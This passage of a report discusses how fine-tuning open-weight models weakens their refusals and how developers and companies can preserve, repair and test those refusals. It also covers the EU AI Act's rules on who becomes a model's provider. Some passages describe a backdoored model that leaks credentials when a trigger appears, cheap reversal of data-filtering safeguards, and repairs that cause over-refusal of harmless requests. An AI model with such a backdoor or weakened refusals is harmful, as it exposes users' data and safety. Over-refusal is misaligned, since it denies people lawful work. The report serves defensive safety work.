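Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, use a simpler rule. During training, they skip examples that would change the weights by an unusually large or small amount, keeping about a fifth of each batch. They trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension in turn. Qwen2.5-7B answered an average of 10.2% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training, and its task accuracy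 rose from 59.1% to 60.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unsafe share was 18.3% instead of 44.2%, with no change in accuracy. Part of the gain came from training on less data, since choosing a fifth of the examples at random reduced the unsafe shares to 31.1% and 31.9%. The method needs 51% more computing.

The two studies reached different conclusions about what makes an example risky. Bach and colleagues found that the largest weight changes came from tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's tendency to write long ones. In the risk-scoring study, the size of the change was a poor guide to risk, and the scores no longer ranked the groups correctly when the researchers didn't correct for size.

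### Protecting refusals during training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of refusals as a problem in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves, then trained adapters for mathematics, programming or judging the tone of film reviews, using several methods meant to prevent forgetting.

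**Penalising drift.** Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}}\right)^2$$

The penalty grows as each weight $\theta_i$ moves away from its value in the safety-trained model, $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$. $F_i$ estimates how much the model's safe behaviour depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. If $\lambda$ is 2, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty when $F_i$ is 10, but only 0.001 when $F_i$ is 0.1. Training therefore tends to change the weights that matter less for safety.

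**Restricting updates.** Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) keeps a set of safety examples and checks each training step against them. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss, the list of numbers showing how the loss responds to each weight, and $g_s$ the gradient of the loss on the safety examples. If $g \cdot g_s$ is negative, a step that improves the task would make the refusals worse. The method then removes the conflicting part:

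$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s$$

In a model with two weights, $g = (1, -1)$ and $g_s = (0, 1)$ would give $g' = (1, 0)$. Training would still change the first weight but not the second. The method protects only the behaviour that the stored examples represent, and only if the steps are small.

**Replaying safety examples.** Dark experience replay (DER) was the most reliable method in the study. It works like this:

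1. Before adaptation, the company collects harmful requests with suitable refusals. It runs them through the safety-trained model and stores the raw scores, $z$, that the model gives to every possible next token.
2. At each training step, it combines a batch of its own examples with some of the stored ones.
3. The training program minimises the task loss plus a penalty for any change in the stored scores:

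$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the scores the model being trained gives to the same stored request. These scores contain more information than the text of a refusal because they also show how likely each alternative was under the model.

The table gives the results for mathematics. Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples, because it penalises changes in the model's internal state while the model processes the company's own data.

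| Llama-2-7B after mathematics training | Harmful requests answered unsafely (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 |

Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look alarming, only in a harder version of the test, where a tenth of the training data was harmful. With DER, 2.3% of the model's answers there were unsafe, but over-refusal was 14.4%, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With LwF, 2.7% of answers were unsafe and over-refusal was 3.0%. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, unsafe answers rose to 55.6% with LwF and 3.5% with DER. A lender that trains on ten years of sales calls can't be sure what they contain, so it has reason to prefer DER despite the extra refusals.

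DER probably causes over-refusal because every stored example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with full answers, seems a natural remedy, though the lender would have to test it. The stored set can be small. DER normally used 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 mathematics problems, and cutting the safety examples to 50 raised unsafe answers only from 2.3% to 3.5% in the harder test.

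The study by Alssum and colleagues probably exaggerates how much a typical company would gain. Their safety training used only 10,000 examples, so it may have been easier to lose than a developer's. Cao and colleagues tested models with the developer's own safety training and found that mathematics training rarely weakened refusals. Alssum and colleagues also had the original safety data, which developers seldom publish. A company could still use replay by taking harmful requests from public test sets and pairing them with the refusals that the downloaded model already gives.

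Other evidence suggests that penalising drift is unreliable. Bach and colleagues found that penalising changes in the model's output probabilities reduced Qwen2.5-7B's share of unsafe answers only from 36.7% to 33.5%. EWC reduced it to 17.4%, but barely helped on Llama-3.1-8B. O-LoRA, which trains each new adapter in directions at right angles to the earlier ones, worked better. It reduced unsafe answers to 16.5% for Qwen and 23.3% for Llama, but lowered Qwen's task accuracy by more than three points.

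One reason may be that safety doesn't decline steadily as the weights move. In the risk-scoring study, Qwen3-8B drifted quickly at first while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1. A lender that tests its assistant halfway through training could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

### Repairing a finished model

Some companies can't repeat the training, for example because they downloaded a model that someone else had already adapted. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, offer a repair called SPECTRA that needs only the original model, the adapted one and some test requests. It builds on the finding that an adapted model often still registers that a request is harmful but acts on it less. The steps are:

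1. Run harmful and harmless requests through the original model and subtract the average internal state for one group from the average for the other. The result, $r$, is called the refusal direction.
2. Run harmful requests through the adapted model and find the part of one layer's output that they activate most. A projection, $\Pi$, keeps this part and discards the rest.
3. Change that layer's weights once, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the repair:

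$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top} \Pi W$$

If the layer's output for some request was $h$, it becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\, r$$

The repair therefore pushes the model towards refusal in proportion to how much a request resembles the harmful ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, a harmful request with $r \cdot \Pi h = 20$ gets a push of 1, while a harmless one with a value of 1 gets a push of 0.05. Chhabra and colleagues found that the refusal signal had weakened in earlier layers of the medical model they examined, so the repair compensates for the loss but doesn't fix its cause.

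They tested it on five public models adapted for medicine, law or finance. The accuracy column uses one standard test for each field.

| Model | Harmful requests in its field answered (%) | Accuracy in its field (%) | Change in refusals of ordinary requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8 → 11.6 | 77.5 → 77.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 65.2 → 63.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 → 7.0 | 66.7 → 70.0 | +0.1 |
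| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0 → 5.4 | 95.5 → 95.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 68.0 → 66.7 | +1.3 |

The finance test had 142 requests. The number that Gemma answered fell from 102 to 10, but Llama's fell only from 12 to 10, which could be chance. The last column compares very well with the results of five other repair methods, which raised refusals on the same 1,000 ordinary instructions by averages of between 7.5 and 94 points. Few of those instructions resemble a forbidden request, though, so the lender would still have to check lawful requests that resemble profiling, such as one for a list of applicants who haven't sent proof of address.

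Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, package a similar repair as a low-rank adapter that a company can attach and remove. They make one adapter for each base model and apply it to public models derived from that base, including a few that had been deliberately made less safe. In the table, higher scores are better, and the last two columns are averages over the adapted models.

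| Base model | Measure | Original | Adapted | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| | Harmless requests accepted | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Safety | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| | Harmless requests accepted | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| | Harmless requests accepted | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Safety | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 |
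| | Harmless requests accepted | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

Adaptation had lowered average safety in only two of the four families. The repair made all four safer than the original, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. The Qwen3-1.7B models had stayed safe but become far too cautious, so they needed the opposite repair. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models got worse on an overall score that also covered cyber misuse and general ability.

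The side effects depend partly on which harmless requests the researchers use to find the direction. When they switched to ordinary instructions for one Qwen model, accepted requests rose by 4.5 points instead of falling by 4.2, but the safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. Small differences deserve little weight, because all three grading models agreed on only 22.4% of the answers.

### What the developer can do before release

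A developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so its most useful measures come before release. It can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train the model to resist modification, and test what a modified version could do.

**Filtering pre-training data** aims to stop the model from learning a dangerous subject at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for text about biological threats. It keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list and sends the rest to a classifier, which decides what to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered and unfiltered text. Those trained on filtered text knew much less about biological threats, with no observed loss of other abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps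 of further training on the subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added in post-training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information provided in their input. Training for 10,000 steps is also inexpensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse this safeguard for less than $100 in computing costs. In their experiments, filtering weakened specialised biology models in the intended area, but further training costing at most about $80 restored the lost ability. The cost rose with model size, so it may be higher for the largest models.

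Filtering therefore protects well against accidents and casual misuse, but much less well against a capable and determined person. For an ordinary company, accidents matter most. Training a model on loan files, for example, can weaken its refusals but is very unlikely to teach it virology.

**Training for resistance** is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers often claim their methods resist thousands of training steps, but independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred. Methods that resist for longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models, also found current defences of this kind largely unsuccessful.

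**Testing a deliberately modified version** shows the developer what others could turn the model into, though it doesn't make the model safer. If that version is too dangerous, the developer can withhold the model's weights or release them in stages. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates filtering and audits with full access to the weights as two of the most important measures. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

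### Severe harms and adjustable defaults

All these methods are meant to preserve the developer's refusals, but a company may have changed some of them on purpose. Suppose 40 of the 200 requests in a safety test are ones the lender wants its assistant to answer, such as how people forge payslips, which its fraud investigators need to know. If the adapted model answers those 40 and refuses the rest, it scores 20% unsafe answers even though it is behaving as the lender intended. A repair that brings the score back to zero would make the model refuse those 40 requests again.

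Safeguards against severe harm differ from adjustable defaults. A severe-harm safeguard stops the model from giving serious help with something like a biological weapon, because the possible damage is enormous and a lender has no legitimate need for the answer. A default is the developer's choice for a general audience, such as adding a warning to financial advice or declining to explain a common fraud. A company that knows its users and its purpose may reasonably choose differently, though who should have the authority to do so is a separate question.

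The available techniques fit this division fairly well. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a tendency such as refusing harmful requests. The developer can make some dangerous knowledge harder to restore while leaving tone, warnings and ordinary refusals open to change. But some severe harms need no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite reminder about a missed payment can also write a threat, and no filter could remove one ability without the other. For these harms, the lender still depends on refusals and checks outside the model.

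Some subjects also have both harmful and legitimate uses. Casper and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where the skills for attack and defence overlap. The forged payslips are a smaller example, since the explanation that helps an investigator would also help a forger. The lender could keep the refusal in the weights as the default, and use run-time instructions and a guard model to allow the explanation only for the fraud team's accounts. That works only if the model follows such instructions reliably.

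This distinction also affects which method to use. Risk scoring might discard examples that teach a legitimate change. SPECTRA strengthens a general refusal direction, so it may bring back refusals that the lender removed on purpose. Replay gives more control because the lender chooses each stored example. The lender can include refusals of severely harmful requests and of requests that break its own rule against profiling, leave out examples of the defaults it has changed, and add full answers to the lawful requests it wants the assistant to handle.

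The lender should then report results for each group separately. The adapted model should refuse severely harmful requests at least as often as the original model did, and it should give useful answers to requests covered by a changed default.

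## How can a company show that an adapted model follows its rules?

The lender can't point to a written rule in the model's weights, so it needs other evidence that its assistant follows the policy. The October 2026 guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA describes how to gather this evidence. Microsoft's account, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), presents the guidance as a shared list of risks, with evaluations and controls. A company works in a fixed order, first establishing where the model came from, then testing how it behaves, and then adding controls.

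### Origin, behaviour and controls

The model's origin comes first because tests can't establish it. Someone may have modified or repackaged a model before the lender downloads it, and the copy may lack the developer's safeguards. As Markovic reports, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards, just as fine-tuning can, and the copy may still do its tasks well enough that the lender notices nothing wrong.

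Their advice is to "establish provenance before behavior" with a cryptographic signature, which works like this:

1. The developer runs the file of weights through a hash function. This produces a short string that changes if anyone alters even one weight.
2. The developer signs the string with a private key and publishes the signature.
3. The lender calculates the string for its own copy and uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches.

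If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk. The lender also has to sign its own work. If it retrains all the weights, the developer's signature no longer matches the file. If it trains an adapter instead, the developer's signature still matches the base model, but the lender has to sign the adapter so that each branch can check it.

Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model. The backdoor made the model disclose a project's credentials whenever its input contained a particular trigger. A behavioural test can't find such a backdoor unless it includes the trigger, however many requests it makes. A signature has limits too, because it identifies who published a file but doesn't show that the publisher is honest or careful.

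For the behavioural tests, Microsoft and NVIDIA sort risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. The examples here apply the categories to the lender.

| Category | A failure the lender might test for |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Text hidden in an applicant's document makes the assistant send files to an outsider |
| Data protection | The assistant reveals one applicant's income while an officer works on another's file |
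| Content | The assistant explains how to forge a payslip to someone outside the fraud team |
| Human and AI interaction | An officer trusts a ranking that the assistant based on incomplete files |
| Bias | The assistant guesses which applicants were born abroad |

Finally, the company has to supply its own controls. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, lists controls such as access controls, usage monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content. Test results help the company decide where these are most needed. If the assistant often guesses at national origin, for example, the lender should put a guard model in front of it.

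On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools based on this guidance, with contributions from Microsoft and other companies. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) describes it as a combination of shared risk definitions, evaluation methods and post-training techniques. A company measures a model's weaknesses, trains the model to reduce them and measures them again. Cisco contributed models and tools for areas such as code security, personal data and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is developing monitors that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal states.

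Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026), an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's announcements, adds that Alice supplied seven datasets based on real attacks and Gray Swan supplied a dozen tests.

Outside rankings can help the lender choose a base model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Techkoll reports that the index starts with cybersecurity and harmful content, so it offers little information about profiling. The developer's own tests may not cover it either. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only one of 37 families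 of open-weight models met all four of the evaluation standards they checked. Neither the rankings nor the developer's tests show how the model behaves after the lender has trained it.

### Testing in pairs

Paired testing matches each forbidden request with a similar lawful one, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. Scale AI used this method in its study of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Some risks in the guidance had no public test, so Scale AI wrote its own tests, including the one with 260 profiling requests. The lawful version of each request is the same task without the profiling. For the lender, a forbidden request might be to rank applicants by income and mark those who were probably born abroad, while the lawful version would be only to rank them by income.

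Scale AI then trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt with reinforcement learning. The first two rows of the table show why a pair of scores is more informative than a single score.

| Model | Profiling requests declined (%) | Lawful twins completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that refuses everything | 100 | 0 |
| A model that answers everything | 0 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt as released | 8 | 99.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt after training | 59 | 99.8 |

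Before training, Bolt answered almost every request. Training made it decline far more profiling requests, and it did no less lawful work in this test. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, which the training data had left out, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden topics. But it still did not decline 41% of the profiling requests on the first try, which is far too many for a lender to rely on the model alone.

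The result for the twins is less impressive than it looks, because removing the profiling from a request also removes the words that might cause a needless refusal. A harder test would ask the assistant which applicants left the birthplace field empty, a lawful question about missing information that still mentions birthplace. Scale AI's test also includes lawful tasks that look like profiling. The company reports slightly more refusals of harmless requests on a separate over-refusal benchmark. The final part of the test changes only a name, a stated trait or a school in a file to check for profiling that nobody asked for.

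Scale AI's other main test, FORTRESS, shows a clearer trade-off. It gives a model 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble them, and lower scores are better on both halves. After training, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's misuse score fell from 25.8 to 15.3, but its over-refusal score rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. Supervised fine-tuning alone had lowered the misuse score to 20.8 without adding refusals, so the extra refusals came with the later stages. A company whose staff often make unusual but lawful requests could reasonably stop after supervised fine-tuning.

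All these FORTRESS figures are for the model with thinking on, so it writes out its reasoning before it answers. With thinking off, its misuse score was 56.4 before training and 38.1 afterwards. Turning thinking on lowered the original model's score by about 31 points, roughly three times as much as training did with thinking on. If the lender turns thinking off to save money, it will learn little from a test with thinking on about the assistant its staff will use.

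Scale AI sells this kind of post-training, and it designed both FORTRESS and the profiling test. It has an interest in good results, so a company that buys the service should also run tests that Scale AI did not help write.

### What 260 tests can show

Any test contains only a sample of the requests that people might make. If a model declined a share $p$ of $n$ independent requests, the usual 95% margin of error is

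$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 59% of 260 requests, the margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.59 \times 0.41 / 260}$, or about 6 points. The model's true rate on such requests is therefore probably between 53% and 65%. The margin for the original 8% is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the improvement.

The 4.5-point rise in over-refusal on FORTRESS is less certain. If the two scores came from separate sets of 500 requests, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.8 points, so the rise is probably real but could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points. Using the same 500 requests both times usually makes the comparison more precise, but calculating how much more requires the individual answers.

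The formula breaks down when a model makes no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose the lender's assistant declines all 260 forbidden requests. If its true failure rate were $q$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-q)^{260}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{260} \approx 1.2\%$$

A model with a perfect score could therefore still fail on about 1.2% of forbidden requests, or 12 in every 1,000. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the lender would need about 3,000 tests with no failures.

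These calculations assume that the tests are independent, which is often untrue. A language model can turn 26 ideas into 260 requests in minutes, but a model that declines one version will probably decline the other nine. For groups of $m$ requests whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of tests is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 260 requests give only as much information as about 70 independent ones, and the margin of error around 59% grows from 6 percentage points to between 11 and 12. The lender would learn more from 50 requests that its loan officers have made, in different branches and for different purposes, than from another 200 paraphrases.

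### Why safety scores shift after fine-tuning

The margin of error accounts only for which requests were sampled. A fine-tuned model's score can also change for reasons unrelated to the sample, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary instructions, saved 150 versions and gave each version the same 440 harmful requests.

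**The training run.** The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, one version of Llama carried out 73% of the harmful requests and another 82%, although both had the same data, settings and amount of training and were tested on the same requests. As with the random seeds in the study by Cao and colleagues, a company can't tell from a single training run how much of a score is luck.

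**Sampling.** A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Fraser and colleagues tested the same versions five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked for insults about Asian students, rebuked the user in one run and produced xenophobic insults in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. The lender should therefore test every setting its staff can choose and ask each question several times.

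Another model, called the judge, usually determines whether an answer is acceptable, because people can't read thousands of answers after every change. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuning can make the judge's verdicts meaningless. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct answer is a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard 3, then classified 49% of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe, up from 27%. But many of those answers were now just a single letter, which the judge often classified as unsafe. After training on true-or-false questions, the figure for the same model was only 5%.

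A lender could easily run into this problem if it trains an assistant to reply only "complete" or "incomplete" to each file. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token that a separate language model calculates for the text. A high value suggests the text is incoherent. The lender could also rewrite its safety tests in the format the assistant uses at work.

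Judges also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a loan officer asks who was probably born abroad, and the assistant replies that it can't tell but offers a ranking by income. A judge that checks for refusals may count this as complying with the request, while one that checks for harm should rate it safe. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers. For the smallest model, compliance rose during training while measured harm fell, so a researcher could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

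Even a fairly good judge is a poor instrument for measuring rare failures. Suppose an assistant breaks the rule in 1% of its answers, and the judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of acceptable answers. The measured failure rate is then

$$0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99 \approx 5.9\%$$

More than four in five of the flagged answers would be false alarms. If the true failure rate doubled to 2%, the measured rate would rise only to 6.7%. The lender should therefore have people check the flagged answers and a random sample of those that passed.

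Fraser and colleagues cite earlier evidence that benchmark scores depend on the system prompt and on how each request is phrased. Scores also depend on which test is used. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave their models 1,840 questions from four sources and used the same judge for all of them. After mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was much safer than the original on questions from one source and less safe on questions from another. Both results may be correct, because the sources contain different requests. But a company that reports only one of them can choose the conclusion it prefers, so the lender should decide which tests count before it sees the results.

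Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that compliance and harm scores agreed more closely in the larger models they tested, and they suspect this is because larger models write more coherent answers.

### What to test again after a change

A test result applies to one version of the assistant with one set of settings. NVIDIA says a model audit should test for drift after customisation, as well as hidden instructions, data leakage, jailbreaks, bias and false statements. Running every test after every small edit would be slow, so the lender can choose tests based on what has changed.

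| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A rule in the policy | Correct the expected answers first, then test the rule, its exceptions and its lawful twins |
| The training data, or a new training run | All the pairs, severe-harm requests and general ability, preferably on several runs |
| The base model | Everything, beginning with the signature, and also how well the new model follows the run-time instructions |
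| Compression, temperature or thinking | All the pairs under the new settings, with repeated answers |
| The documents or tools the assistant can use | Data leakage and hidden instructions |
| The judge | The old answers, so that a new judge doesn't look like a change in the assistant |

When a rule changes, it is easy to forget to correct the expected answers in the test set. If New York's ZIP-code rule were repealed, for example, the assistant would lose marks on an uncorrected test set for following the new policy.

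When the lender compares two versions on the same requests, it should look at the requests where the result changed. Suppose the old version handled 250 of 260 forbidden requests correctly and the new one handled 244. If the new version failed six requests that the old one had passed and fixed none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. If it failed 12 and fixed 6, the total would fall by the same amount, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 24% of the time. Repeated answers and a second training run would help show whether the new version is really worse.

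The lender also needs test requests that it never uses for training. Developers who see a failed test tend to add similar examples to the training data, and the assistant may then pass that test without having learned the rule. Fresh requests from the assistant's logs reduce this problem and show how staff have begun to use the assistant. With each result, the lender should keep the hash of the weights, the policy, the settings, the name and version of the judge, and the full answers, so that an auditor could repeat the test or judge the old answers again.

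### Passing the tests and obeying the law

These tests compare the assistant's behaviour with the lender's policy, and the policy may be wrong about the law. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes safety benchmarks as normative, meaning they contain a judgement about how a model ought to behave. If the lender's lawyers have misread a rule, the expected answers contain the same mistake, and the assistant can score 100% while breaking the law.

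Most tests also consist of single requests. *AILuminate*, an industry benchmark for AI risks, lists this among its limitations, along with uncertainty about the judge. A loan officer might ask for a list of surnames, then for the languages applicants wrote their letters in, and finally for a ranking that uses both. Each request could pass on its own, even though together they amount to profiling.

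Many legal duties don't concern the model's answers. Cooley points out that a company running its own model also has to comply with privacy, cybersecurity and data breach notification requirements. To show that it meets them, the lender needs evidence about its staff, contracts and computer systems.

A regulator may also care more about who received loans than about what the assistant refused to do. An assistant that declines every profiling request could still rank applicants by how long they have lived at their address, which would disadvantage recent immigrants. To detect this, the lender would have to compare decisions across groups of applicants, using records of their origin or a reliable substitute. If the law forbids the lender to record applicants' origin, it may be unable to make the comparison directly.

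## Who is legally responsible for a modified model?

A lender is legally responsible for its lending decisions, whatever model it uses. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by religion or national origin, with no exception for those using someone else's software. It is less clear who must document a modified model, assess its risks and deal with regulators about it.

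In the EU, legal responsibility depends on whether the law is being applied to a model or a system. Roughly, the model is the trained component, and the system is the product that people use, with its interface, instructions and filters. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the definitions of the two terms ambiguous and inconsistent. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus everything around it. Under these definitions, the lender modifies the model when it trains an adapter, but modifies only the system when it edits its guard model's policy.

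The EU AI Act places its main duties on the provider, and it distinguishes the provider of a model from the provider of a system. The lender could be either, both or neither.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't specify when a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider. The Commission addressed this in July 2025 in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. As an indicative test, the Commission compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original:

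$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. For many language models it is approximately

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Suppose the lender downloads a model with 32 billion parameters that the developer trained on 36 trillion tokens.

| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original |
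|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| The one-third line | 12 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Continued training on a large collection of text | 200 billion | 3.8 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Training on 6,400 answers of 500 tokens | 3.2 million | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00001% |

Continued training on 200 billion tokens, about as many as Thomson Reuters used, comes to one-sixtieth of the threshold. The share would be the same for a model of any size, because $P$ appears in both amounts and cancels out. The last row is closer to what the lender needs to teach its model a rule about profiling.

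A company can also estimate the operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of processors by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Scale AI's 27 GPU-hour training run would have taken about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations if it used NVIDIA H100 processors at half their peak speed.

If a company doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it, fallback figures apply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* gives these as a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ if it is not. The lower figure, 3.3 × 10²², can give a very different result from the main test. The 200-billion-token run in the table would slightly exceed it, although that run used less than 1% of the original computing. A company planning a run of that size should therefore find the developer's published token count,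 or make a documented estimate, before it starts. The computing needed for the lender's 6,400 answers is far below either figure.

### What a new model provider has to do

If modifying a model makes a company its new provider, the company's duties cover only the modification. The European Commission says the company has to document its changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, again limited to the data it used for the modification. A company based outside the EU has to appoint a representative there.

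Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. A lender that keeps its modified weights private couldn't use this exemption, since it applies only to models whose weights and usage information are public.

Systemic-risk models have stricter rules and don't qualify for the open-source exemption. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models. If the lender's 36-trillion-token model had 70 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, the original training would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the presumption would apply. Anyone who modified that model enough to become its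 provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the modified model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft.

A company can also become the provider without training anything, if the original developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and the company builds the model into a system there anyway. The lender should check the licence for such an exclusion. The rule would apply even though only the lender's own loan officers use the assistant, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally in ways that affect people's rights.

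### Small runs with large effects

The one-third rule measures the computing used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training a Llama model on 100 ordinary examples made it far less safe but took a negligible fraction of the computing Meta had originally used to train it.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, make this objection to the version of the rule that the Commission put out for consultation. They point to emergent misalignment as evidence that a small dataset can change a model's risks. They also describe a gap in the law. If an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech, the original developer didn't do the training and may not know about it. If the organisation is not a provider either, nobody has to assess the new model's risks.

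They consider three ways to classify modifications:

- **By risk alone.** Every fine-tuning run could create a new provider unless thorough tests show that the risks haven't materially changed. This fits the purpose of the Act but would burden small companies that lack the staff to run such tests.
- **By computing alone.** This is the Commission's approach. It is easy to apply but misses small runs that do a lot of damage, and it doesn't work at all for changes that involve no training, such as new run-time instructions.
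- **By computing and consequences.** Hacker and Holweg prefer this one. A company becomes the provider if it crosses the one-third line or if a structured review finds that the modification creates major risks.

The review, called consequence scanning, comes from an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Training on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, but training on demographically skewed data might not if the model will help decide who gets housing or car insurance. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would pass, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files probably wouldn't.

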